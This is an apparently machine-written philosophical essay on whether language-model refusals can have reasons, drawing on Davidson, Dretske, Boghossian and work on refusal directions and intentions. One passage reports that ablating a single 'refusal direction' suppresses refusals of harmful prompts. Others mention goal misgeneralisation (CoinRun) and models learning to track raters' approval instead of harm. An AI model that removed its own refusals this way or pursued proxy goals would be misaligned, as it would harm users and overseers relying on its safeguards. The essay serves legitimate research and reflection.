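# Whether neural network refusals can have reasons in the causal sense

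## Reasons, causes and refusals

A reason for action is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. People cite reasons both to justify what they did and to explain it, and since the 1960s a central question in the philosophy of action has been whether such explanations are causal. Philosophers first asked this about people, but the question now also arises for large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models refuse some requests, and researchers can look inside them for the causes. They find learned numerical patterns of activity, some of which push the output towards a refusal and others towards an answer, but none of which is a sentence stating a reason. Whether such a refusal can have a reason in the sense that a person's refusal does depends partly on what the networks contain and partly on what it is to act for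 a reason.

### Kinds of reason

Suppose a colleague asks to borrow Ruth's car for the weekend, and she refuses. The brakes are badly worn, which favours refusing whether or not Ruth knows about it. Philosophers call a fact that favours an action a *normative* reason for it. But Ruth isn't thinking about the brakes. She refuses because he returned the car two days late last time. This is her *motivating* reason, the consideration in the light of which she acts. She also slept only four hours and has been saying no to everybody since breakfast. The bad night may well explain her refusal, since she would have lent him the car if she were rested, but it is a merely *explanatory* reason because she doesn't take it to count in favour of refusing.

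These distinctions follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which uses the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity favours introducing it, and may also be what motivates her. A corrupt minister could introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, in which case the reason that favours the tax is not the reason that motivates her. An earlier edition of the entry uses Othello to separate motivating from explanatory reasons. His jealousy explains why he kills Desdemona, but in his eyes her infidelity is what counts in favour of killing her. The infidelity never happened, so a motivating reason need not be a fact, as long as the agent believes it is one.

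Reasons can also conflict. Ruth's colleague wants the car to visit his mother in hospital. Ruth knows this and gives it some weight, but refuses anyway. The late return is a *pro-reason*, since it favours refusing, and the hospital visit is a *con-reason*, a reason she has against refusing, which is outweighed. It is easy to say that the late return caused the refusal, but much harder to say what, if anything, the hospital visit caused.

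### Davidson's challenge

When the American philosopher Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes, according to the history of the debate in *Reasons, actions, and the will*. The essay, now the first in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), did more than any other to change their minds.

According to Davidson, someone who acts for a reason must have a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believe that her action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles, social conventions, lifelong tastes and passing urges. Someone can have a pro attitude towards an action without thinking it worth doing. Davidson gives the example of a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never believes it a good idea. The attitude and the belief together make up the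 *primary reason*. When Ruth refuses to lend her car, her primary reason is that she wants to keep it away from people who return it late and believes that refusing will do so.

A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions of it. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, and unknowingly alerts a prowler. This is one action with several descriptions, and his wish for light is his reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler. A chat model's refusal can likewise be described as a string of words, an apology or the withholding of some information, and something that explains the apology might not explain the withholding.

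So far nothing in the account mentions causes, and Davidson's opponents thought it could stop here. On their view, to give someone's reason is to redescribe what she did so that it fits into a familiar pattern of purposes, rules and practices. Davidson agrees that reasons do this but denies that it is enough. If Ruth had known about the brakes, she would have had two reasons for refusing, either of which would make the refusal sensible, but she might still have refused only because of the late return. Both reasons fit the pattern equally well, so the pattern can't distinguish the one she acted on from the one she merely had. The account leaves out that, in Davidson's words, "the agent performed the action because he had the reason". He reads that "because" causally and concludes that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

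This view is *causalism*, the causal account of reasons. For Davidson, a reason is a pair of mental states. Many later philosophers use the word "reason" for the consideration (the late return) and say that being in those mental states is what it is for Ruth to have that reason. On that usage, causalism is the view that acting for a reason is being caused to act, in the right way, by having it. Davidson's challenge is the same on either usage.

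Davidson's challenge falls short of a proof because it rests on the lack of a satisfactory alternative, and somebody might supply one. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, reports that most philosophers have sided with Davidson since 1963 but holds that several opponents, including Carl Ginet and George Wilson, have met the challenge. Capraru instead defends causalism by arguing that people often do what they have reason to do, which is easy to understand if their reasons cause their actions but would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence.

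Two of Davidson's replies to objections apply fairly well to machines. Critics had argued that causes require laws, and that no law predicts what people will do when, for example, they are threatened. Davidson answers that a causal claim requires only that some law cover the two events under some description, which may be neurological or physical. A hurricane reported on page 5 of the *Times* can cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of the *Tribune* without any law relating events reported on those pages. By the same argument, a reason could cause a network's refusal even though the only exact laws of the network's behaviour are laws of arithmetic. Davidson also allows that people can be wrong about which of their motives caused an action. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive led to the poisoning.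 An agent's own report is therefore fallible evidence of the cause.

### The climber

A primary reason can cause an event without the agent acting on that reason. Davidson's "Freedom to Act" (1973) describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen. His pro attitude and matching belief caused the loosening and would rationalise it, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally.

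Philosophers call such cases *deviant causal chains*. In some, the chain goes wrong outside the agent. A man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Requiring events to follow the route the agent had planned might exclude this case, but it doesn't exclude the climber's, because there the chain went wrong before he did anything. Davidson points out that it doesn't help to require the want and the belief to first cause a further want, to loosen his hold, because one can then ask how this further want caused the loosening. He concluded that attitudes must cause an action "in the right way" and despaired of spelling out what the right way is. Others have tried to spell it out, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* records little agreement that any of their proposals succeeds.

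Anyone who claims that an internal state is a model's reason for refusing has to show that the state causes the refusal and that it does so in the right way, which is more like deciding than like accidentally losing one's grip. The experiments on refusal mostly test whether the state causes the refusal. It is hard to say what experiment would test whether it does so in the right way, because there is no agreed account of what the right way is.

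### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It takes in text split into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *pretraining*, an algorithm runs the model on enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The pretrained model continues text but has no consistent tendency to answer questions or decline them. Given a question about a dangerous dose, it might continue with the answer, more questions, or a forum-style argument.

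Developers then train the model further on example conversations and ratings of its replies by people or other models. This training makes useful replies more probable, and for some kinds of request it makes an apology and a refusal more probable than an answer. Developers may write down a policy and use it to produce the examples or ratings. But the training changes the model's weights, which do not contain the policy as a rule that the model looks up.

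The model generates its reply one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. A refusal therefore begins with an ordinary word, such as "I", and much of the computation that determines whether the model apologizes or answers has to happen before that word appears. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they generate it the same way.

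The model turns the incoming text into probabilities by passing it through a stack of layers. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, describe the transformer, the standard design for these models, as a set of parallel streams, one for each token of the input. Each stream is a long list of numbers, called *activations*, that every layer reads from and writes to. The weights are the same for every conversation, but the activations depend on the text, so if anything in the model corresponds to taking account of this user's request, the activations are the place to look for it.

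Researchers look there for *features*, learned patterns of activation that respond to some recognisable property of the text. A network can represent many more features than it has artificial neurons, with some interference between them, which is known as superposition. Features therefore don't match neurons one to one, and it is more useful to treat the activations at one point in the network as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is then often a *direction* in that space, and the position shifts along it as the property becomes more or less marked.

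The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), researchers ran models on 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, recorded the activations at the last token of each, and averaged them over each set. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the average for the harmful prompts at a given layer, and $\mathbf{v}$ the average for the harmless ones, they computed

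$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

where the denominator scales the result to length one. They call this the refusal direction. The recipe comes from work that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. As *Minionese* (2026) summarises it, that work found that deleting this single direction from the activations suppresses refusals of harmful prompts, and that adding it produces refusals of innocent ones. Researchers have since found whole families of directions that can do the same job.

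Averaging requires the researcher to decide beforehand what to contrast with what. A *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a second network, which researchers train to split each activation into a small number of parts from a very large stock of learned directions:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i \, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a learned direction, and each $f_i$ is the strength of that feature on the present input. Nearly all of the strengths are zero. Researchers then read the passages on which a given feature is strong and try to name it. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to search for the features behind refusals in Llama and Gemma models. It found features for sexual content, uncertainty, and support or guidance, but features for punctuation and programming syntax also kept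 appearing. A punctuation feature may well help to cause a refusal, but it is hard to see what consideration it could be.

Finding that a pattern in a model's activations correlates with harmful requests does not show that the pattern affects the model's output. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with a sensitive enough instrument could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but no one would conclude that the pond represents the word. To test whether a pattern has an effect, researchers use an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can remove a component (ablation), push the activations along a direction (*steering*), or copy a component from one run of the model into another (activation patching). Suppose a model is processing a sentence about the capital of Germany, and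 patching in a component from a run about France makes it output "Paris". Then that component carries information about the country, and the model's answer depends on it. These methods rely on a familiar idea of causation, that one thing causes another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second. Steering often changes the activations by far more than any ordinary input would, so the model's response may not reveal how it works on ordinary inputs.

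Millière and Buckner also report that, on mainstream philosophical theories, an activation pattern represents a property only if it carries information about the property, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the property. The pond meets at most the first condition.

### A nurse asks about a dose

Suppose a user tells a chat model that she is a nurse and asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. Somebody could use the answer to hurt themselves or another person, and this possible harm (H) counts in favor of refusing. But a nurse can use the answer to keep patients below that dose, and this legitimate purpose (L) counts against refusing. The model can't check that she is a nurse, which may weaken L but doesn't remove it. If the model refuses, and if it can have reasons at all, H looks like a pro-reason and L like a con-reason.

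A sceptic might object that the model contains no explicit representation of either. "Explicit representation" can mean several things, and each version of the objection needs to be considered separately.

The weakest of them concerns a *carried consideration*. The model carries H if some internal state stands for the harmfulness of the request in a way that meets Millière and Buckner's conditions. There is evidence that models have states of roughly this kind, and that these states are distinct from the refusal itself. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, finding the second by contrasting requests that the model refused with requests that it accepted. Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, though the harmfulness direction did so much less often on Qwen2 and Llama2. The two directions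 had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 on Llama2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, and in a further test steering along them had opposite effects. The subtraction with 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts could not have shown this, because chat models refuse most harmful prompts and few harmless ones, so that contrast mixes harmfulness with refusal.

The claim that the model *represents H as a reason* is stronger, because it requires the model to also represent H as counting against answering. A person can know a fact without treating it as a reason. Ruth might know that her brakes are worn but never connect this with lending the car. Similarly, a state in the model could represent harmfulness and raise the probability of an apology even if nothing in the network represented the relation between the two.

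A *stated reason*, finally, is one that appears in words in the model's answer or written reasoning, such as "I can't give the figure because someone might come to harm" in a reply to the nurse. Training can make such a sentence probable whatever caused the refusal. The answer might cite H when the actual cause was just the presence of a drug name. The model might also carry H, refuse because of it, and output only an apology. A representation need not take the form of a sentence, so a network with no sentence about harm inside it might still carry H, and might also represent H as a reason.

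Views differ on how much of this the nurse's refusal needs in order to have a reason. On the most permissive view, the model refused for the reason H if a learned feature that carries H caused the refusal in the right way. A more demanding view also requires the model to represent H as counting against answering. Philosophers in the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) deny that giving a reason is naming a cause, so on their view no discovery about the causes of the refusal could by itself establish what the reason for it was.

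## The view that learned features can be reasons

On the most permissive view, the possible harm (H) can be the model's reason for refusing the nurse even if nothing in the model represents it as a reason. Much of the case for this view is that people often seem to act for a reason without thinking of it as a reason.

### Acting for a reason without seeing it as one

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has been brought up to believe that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two men looking for runaways ask him who is on his raft. He can't bring himself to tell them, so he lies, and afterwards he thinks he has done wrong.

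The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck acted for a good moral reason. While travelling and talking with Jim, he has kept noticing things that show Jim is a person like himself, and this stops him from betraying Jim. He never concludes that Jim's being a person is a reason to protect him, and his explicit moral beliefs all favour betrayal. If Arpaly is right, a consideration can move someone as a reason even though he doesn't believe it is one. A critic might answer that Huck does treat Jim's humanity as counting against betrayal, though he can't put this into words. But if representing something as a reason requires neither words nor belief, a network might do it too, and it becomes harder to say what such representation involves beyond having the right effects.

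Acting for a reason doesn't always require deliberation either. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder point out in "Deliberation and Acting for Reasons" (2012) that deliberating is itself something people do, often for reasons. Ruth might stop to think about her colleague's request because the car is expensive. If she could act for a reason only after deliberating, she would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. Arpaly and Schroeder therefore treat deliberation as a tool that helps people respond to reasons, something people must already be able to do without it.

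Peter Railton's "How to Engage Reason" (2004) uses a similar regress to argue against requiring a further representation for every reason. Suppose H can move an agent only through the thought that H is a reason to refuse. That thought also has to move her, and in the right way, unlike the thoughts that loosened the climber's grip. If that always takes another thought, she will never refuse. So some state has to move her without the help of a further state, and the permissive view says that the state carrying H can be that state. The regress doesn't establish this, because it only rules out requiring a further representation at every step. Someone could consistently require one at the first step and none after that.

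Work on animals also supports this view. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, holds that nonhuman animals can have reasons for action that are tied to a specific context, even though they lack full conceptual abilities. She adds that these reasons are the animal's own only if the animal can make mistakes and its reasons have some holism, meaning roughly that they bear on one another.

These arguments remove some requirements that a network would probably fail. They don't show that a network meets the remaining ones, because Hurley's animals, Huck and Ruth all already have minds. A defender of the permissive view still has to explain how a pattern of activation could affect behaviour because of what it stands for.

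### Dretske on content as a cause

The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain how an organism's reasons can cause its behavior in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). According to *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010), he started from the causal account of reasons. He worried that a meaningful state might cause things without its meaning making any difference. A soprano's high note can shatter a glass, and it would do so whatever the words meant. Activations in a network raise the same worry, since the network multiplies and adds them in the same way whatever they are about.

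Dretske's solution has several steps, which *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) explains using a rat that learns to press a lever. When someone else moves the rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything. Dretske's first step is to treat behaviour as a process in which an internal state $C$ causes a movement $M$, so to explain the behaviour is to explain why $C$ causes $M$.

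The second step is *indication*. One condition indicates another if the two are strongly correlated, as a wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew quickly in its fifth year. Some state of the rat's nervous system occurs when the light in its cage is on, so that state indicates that the light is on. At first this state has no connection to the lever.

The rat then happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food. Pressing brings food only when the light is on, so as the rat learns, the state that indicates the light gradually comes to cause pressing. The state acquires this role *because* it indicates the light, and a state that occurred at random would not have acquired it.

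On Dretske's account, the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, which makes it a representation. The state can now misrepresent, for instance if something other than the light sets it off, because a thing with a function can fail to perform it. Indication alone can't be mistaken, since a condition indicates only what is actually there. Dretske is willing to call a state with this function a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one. Its content helps explain the rat's behaviour because what the state indicated is part of why $C$ now causes $M$.

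This answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause. Lockery and Stich imagine visiting a friend whose garage door opens as the day gets warmer. The rise in temperature bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. Dretske would call the rise in temperature the *triggering cause*. The *structuring cause* is whatever led the friend to connect the thermostat to the door, perhaps a wish to let the dog out in warm weather. It explains why this trigger has this effect and no other. Dretske later used the example of a computer mouse in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004). Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. He holds that facts about representation can be structuring causes of what an animal does even though biological events trigger it.

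### A model trained to refuse

Dretske's scheme fits refusal training fairly closely. Let $C$ be a pattern of activation that tends to occur when a request is harmful, and let $M$ be the output of a refusal. Suppose that at first the model often answers when $C$ is present. During training, raters prefer refusals to answers when the request is harmful, so the training algorithm adjusts the weights until $C$ makes $M$ more likely. If $C$ had occurred equally often with harmful and harmless requests, refusing when it was present would have been rated no better than refusing at random, and the ratings would not have led the algorithm to strengthen the connection from $C$ to $M$.

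When the nurse asks about the painkiller, her message is the triggering cause of the refusal. It produces $C$, which makes a refusal probable. Someone could describe every multiplication in this process without mentioning harm. The structuring cause lies in the training and does involve harm, because $C$ leads to refusals as a result of having occurred with harmful requests. A defender of the permissive view can say that refusing *because* of H consists in having a structuring cause of this kind.

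Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, reads indication as requiring that the indicated condition be certain, given the sign and some fixed background. No feature of a language model is likely to track harmfulness that well, so applying Dretske's account to these features requires loosening the standard to strong correlation.

Ludwig also objects to the account itself. He finds it implausible that when people ask why somebody did something, they are asking about her learning history. If you became convinced that a person had come into existence five minutes ago, you would still explain her behaviour by her reasons. The corresponding case for a model is a set of weights that came about by accident and exactly matched those of a trained model. Both models would refuse the same requests through the same computations, but Dretske would have to say that only the trained one refused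 for a reason.

A second objection is that $C$ acquires its content too late for that content to explain why $C$ causes refusals. On Dretske's account, $C$ has the function of indicating harm only once training has made it cause refusals because it indicated harm. So $C$ came to cause refusals because of its earlier correlation with harm, not because of its function. Language models may partly avoid this objection because they go through two kinds of training. If a pattern already had the function of indicating danger after pretraining, where it helped to predict text about poisons and accidents, it had its content before refusal training connected it to refusals. Even so, refusal training would favour the pattern for its correlation with the ratings, whatever function it had acquired earlier, so Ludwig could repeat his objection.

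His third objection is that a belief can have many different effects. If Ludwig believes that you have insulted him, he may hit you, insult you back, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. A link from one state to one movement can't account for this, and Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could produce anything more flexible. The permissive view can answer this objection more easily for networks than for Dretske's rat. Training adjusts millions of weights together, over many kinds of request, and the effect of one pattern depends on which others are active. A state that carries H might lead to a refusal in one conversation and to an answer with a warning in another. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in actual models, but nothing in the way they learn prevents it.

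### A definition without a history

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts, and connects it to the agent's reasons for choosing the action, without mentioning how the agent came to be as it is. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would want to just as much if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

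In general, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Ward and colleagues refine this definition to allow for several reasons at once and for uncertainty. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these would be enough on its own. The refined definition therefore allows a set of outcomes, together with the set of settings (ways the world might be) in which the agent intends to cause them. It requires that no smaller sets would do, which excludes side effects such as being signed up for the charity's newsletter.

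In symbols, let $\pi$ be what the agent does across the possible settings and $\hat{\pi}$ an alternative. Let $U$ be how good things turn out by the agent's own lights. The central condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{Y_\pi \mid W}\big]$$

where the subscript on the right means that the outcomes $Y$, in the settings $W$, are fixed at what they would have been under $\pi$. The agent intends the outcomes in $Y$ if fixing them makes the alternative at least as good and fixing anything less does not.

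Now apply this to the nurse, with invented numbers. Suppose that the model behaves as if helping a genuine nurse were worth 2 and harm to somebody cost 50, and as if one user in ten who sent this message would misuse the answer. Refusing is worth 0. Answering is worth

$$0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 50 = -3.2$$

so the model refuses. Next, fix it so that no harm follows in the misuse setting even if the model answers. Answering is then worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, which is more than 0. The condition holds, and nothing smaller would satisfy it, so the model refuses with the intention of preventing harm. The refusal may also mean that the nurse has to telephone the pharmacy. Guaranteeing that she would have to telephone anyway leaves answering at $-3.2$ or worse, so this is a side effect.

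The example also shows that intending an outcome differs from having a reason. If the user really is a nurse and would have used the figure safely, no harm would have occurred whatever the model did. On this definition, an agent can't intentionally cause what would have happened anyway, so the model did not intentionally prevent harm *in her case*, even though it refused her because harm was possible. The mismatch disappears if the risk of harm itself counts as an outcome, since refusing her lowers that risk even if she is genuine. The con-reason L, her legitimate purpose, is never an intended outcome. It only contributes the 2 points that make answering attractive once the harm is removed.

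The definition applies to the agent's own representation of what its actions would cause, so the model would need to represent in some way that *answering* could lead to harm. A feature that responds to harmful requests is not enough, though the model does not have to represent H as a reason.

Researchers can't easily find that picture in a network, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test. They guarantee an outcome in advance and see whether the system then acts differently. They told GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, that the user thought he was having a heart attack, and asked whether he should chew some aspirin. It told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When they added that an ambulance was already on the way, it told him to chew the aspirin unless he was allergic. They take this as evidence that it intended its first reply to get him to seek medical help.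 To run the same test on the nurse's request, researchers could specify a painkiller that no longer exists, so that the answer couldn't hurt anybody. If the model then gave the figure, this would be some evidence that it had refused the original request in order to prevent harm.

Another of their examples shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach him to make C-4, since it stopped once he knew. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Either way, the added sentence did more than establish that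 he already knew how to make C-4. Almost any sentence telling a language model that an outcome is guaranteed will also change which of its features are active.

### What plays the part of the desire

For Davidson, a primary reason includes both a pro attitude and a belief. A state that carries H could perhaps stand in for the belief that answering might hurt somebody, but a poisoner could have the same belief and gladly answer. The permissive view therefore also needs something in the model that functions as a desire to avoid the harm.

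Dretske's theory does include desires. As Ludwig explains it, the rat's desire for food is its tendency to form links between internal states and movements when those movements bring food. In a language model, the corresponding tendency belongs to the training algorithm, a separate program that developers normally stop running on the model before they release it. The released model keeps the links but not the tendency to form them. Schroeder's theory of desire raises a similar problem. He defends it with Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), and the two also make the best case that reasons don't require deliberation. On this theory, to desire something is, roughly, for the representation of it to count as a reward that drives learning. A chat model whose weights no longer change would probably have no desires in this sense.

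One reply is that a history of learning is enough. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) counts systems trained by trial and error as agents even after they can no longer learn, because their outputs still result from the right kind of learning. This seems reasonable about people, since someone whose brain injury kept her from forming new habits could still want a drink.

Another reply locates the desire in the weights. Davidson's pro attitudes are varied, but they all dispose people to act, so the disposition to refuse when H is present might simply *be* an aversion to harm. This reasoning is not enough on its own, because it would also give the model an aversion to commas if a comma made refusals more likely. Calling a disposition a desire is informative only if the disposition also shows up in other behaviour, for example if a model that refuses the nurse because of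 H also warns users about dangers they haven't asked about and prefers the safer of two plans. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that believing a house is on fire is quite different from intending to set it on fire, and that researchers have hardly investigated whether networks realise such a difference. Until they have investigated this, the missing desire is probably the biggest gap in the permissive view.

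### Harm or the raters' approval

Training rewarded the model for replies that raters scored highly, not for preventing harm. The feature that leads to refusals may therefore have the function of indicating requests that raters *would mark* as harmful. If so, the nurse's refusal has a rather different reason from the one it appeared to have.

One problem for Dretske's account is that a state can indicate many things at once. If the tree grew in a dry region, its wide fifth ring indicates both a wet year and fast growth. Williams and colleagues describe the general problem as finding what makes a representation stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. If raters mark all and only the harmful requests, the same pattern tracks both harm and the raters' marks.

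A defender can reply that the objection confuses the reward in training with what the learned state represents. The rat's learning depended on food, but the state that makes it press the lever represents the light. High ratings correspond to the food. The light corresponds to whatever feature of the requests meant that refusing them earned high ratings, and if the raters were doing their job, that was mostly harmfulness. Children likewise learn not to hit each other partly through their parents' approval, and few people would conclude that an adult who refuses to hit someone must be doing it to please her parents.

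This reply works less well where raters make systematic mistakes. Suppose they had marked every question that named a drug as harmful. Refusing would then have been rewarded whenever a drug name appeared, and the feature would most plausibly indicate the drug name. Ward and colleagues discuss a case of this kind from CoinRun, a video game in which a program is supposed to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and when researchers moved it, the program ignored it and still ran to the end. Another program, trained with coins in many different places, did pursue the coin. Varied training can therefore separate two goals that would otherwise look the same.

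But the coin itself determined the score in that game, whereas refusal training depends only on the raters' marks. More varied requests will therefore separate harm from drug names only if the raters can tell them apart. Where they can't, training reinforces whatever they respond to. Nobody was poisoned during training, so a feature can at most have come to indicate that a request is of a kind that *could* lead to harm. That is close enough to H for the nurse's case. The defender can reasonably claim that a feature indicates the risk of harm only where raters judged that risk well.

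### Thermostats

A thermostat has an internal state that varies with the temperature and turns on the heating. *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, illustrates the structure of belief and desire with a thermostat that "wants" the room to be warmer and "thinks" that closing a switch will make it warmer. If the permissive view implies that a thermostat turns on the heating for a reason, most people would take this as a sign that the view is flawed.

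Ward and colleagues' behavioural test doesn't obviously exclude thermostats. If somebody guarantees the room will be warm, the thermostat stops turning on the heating, so it passes. Ward and colleagues acknowledge the test covers a very broad range of systems, and say that attributing intentions becomes more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent.

Dretske excludes thermostats by requiring learning. An engineer connected the thermostat's metal strip to the switch because of what the strip indicates, so the relevant reasons were the engineer's. Butlin reports that Daniel Dennett challenged this requirement by asking why learning should matter more than evolution or design. Part of the answer is that without it, plants would also have reasons, which it would be odd to say. For example, the flowers of the scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discusses, change colour at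 the height of summer, presumably because of some internal state that tracks the season.

A chat model is harder to place on either side of this line. Its developers want it to refuse harmful requests, much as the engineer wants the heating to come on. But they don't connect a harmfulness feature to refusal by hand. They set up the training, and the algorithm finds the connection from examples. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* had already mentioned learning in neural networks.

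Butlin considers the learning requirement too permissive. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into a thousand categories, learned to produce the label "panda" in response to a pattern of activation because that pattern occurred with pictures of pandas. It meets all of Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to the consequences of outputs. For example, a program trained on a video game by trial and error learns to make moves that score nothing immediately but let it score later. AlexNet couldn't learn this way because its labels don't affect which picture comes next.

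By this standard, a model that has only been pretrained is not an agent, and neither is one that has only learned to imitate examples of good refusals. Training on ratings is harder to classify. Typically the model writes a reply to a prompt, receives a score, and moves on to an unrelated prompt. If the whole reply counts as one output, nothing the model does affects what it sees next, and Butlin denies that systems trained on such problems are generally agents. If each token counts as an output, every output becomes part of the next input, and the training rewards an opening "I" for the apology it leads to. Models trained on long tasks, where they run a program and have to deal with the result, meet the standard more easily. So two models could refuse the nurse in the same words because of the same feature, and only one would be acting. Butlin accepts this kind of consequence because he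 thinks agency depends on a system's history as well as its present dispositions.

Someone who doesn't want to rely so heavily on history can instead distinguish a model from a thermostat by what each does now. For Bennett, a thermostat doesn't call for an explanation by beliefs and desires, because a single simple mechanism accounts for everything it does. Hurley's requirement that reasons bear on one another would probably exclude the thermostat too, since its one state can't be weighed against any other. A model that refused every message containing the name of a drug would be in the same position. The permissive view has a much stronger case if the same state responds to danger in differently worded requests, and if its effect on the answer depends on other information the model has, such as that the user is a nurse.

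## The view that a reason must be represented as a reason

Suppose a model has everything the permissive view asks for. One pattern of activation carries the possible harm (H) in the nurse's request and pushes the output towards a refusal. Another carries her legitimate purpose (L) and pushes it towards an answer. Training connected both patterns to the output because of what they stand for. In the simplest case the model computes something like

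$$s = a\,h - b\,l$$

where $h$ and $l$ are the strengths of the two features, $a$ and $b$ are positive weights, and a refusal becomes more likely as $s$ rises. A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the model refused for a reason. A pair of scales tips towards the heavier pan, and each weight makes a difference to the result, but nobody thinks the scales tip for a reason. On this more demanding view, H can be the model's reason only if the model also represents H as counting against answering, and nothing in the formula obviously does that.

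### Taking one thing to support another

Much of the case for the demanding view comes from work on inference, the step from some beliefs to a further belief. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second directly, without the roundabout causal chain of the stampeding pigs example, but he doesn't infer the suffering from the fun. Boghossian, following the logician Gottlob Frege, thinks this is because the man doesn't take the first thought to support the second. Under Boghossian's *taking condition*, someone who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of that.

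Boghossian holds that the same is true of action. A consideration was someone's reason for acting only if she took it at the time to support the action, and this led her to act. Ruth meets this condition if she sees the late return as favouring a refusal. A model in which H only makes an apology more probable looks more like the depressive.

The taking condition also explains why people can't infer everything that follows from what they believe. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but an ordinary person couldn't infer it from them in one step, even if she didn't mind being irrational. According to Boghossian, this is because she can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem without the proof. Developers could presumably train a network to go straight from the axioms to the theorem, since training can link almost any input to almost any output. If Boghossian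 is right, that step would not be an inference.

There is also something absurd about saying "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think they're wet." *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) compares absurdities of this kind to Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it." Boghossian thinks the taking condition explains them. The paper instead proposes judging theories of inference by whether they can explain the absurdity, without assuming the taking condition from the start.

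As Boghossian acknowledges in a note, adding the taking condition does not solve the problem of deviant causal chains, which is the hardest problem for the causal account. The taking itself has to cause the conclusion in the right way. Davidson's climber might take the weight on the rope to be a reason for letting go, and this thought might unnerve him so much that he loses his grip.

### Two kinds of purposive action

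People do some purposive things without thinking about their reasons. Suppose you see the last bus about to leave and start running. You may have no thought that settles whether you are running to reach the bus before it leaves or to get the driver to see you and wait. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill 2001) calls such actions "information-based but unreflective" and distinguishes them from actions done for reasons. An unreflective action occurs because it is in fact a reasonable way of achieving a purpose, whereas an action done for reasons occurs partly because the agent is aware of her reasons *as* reasons.

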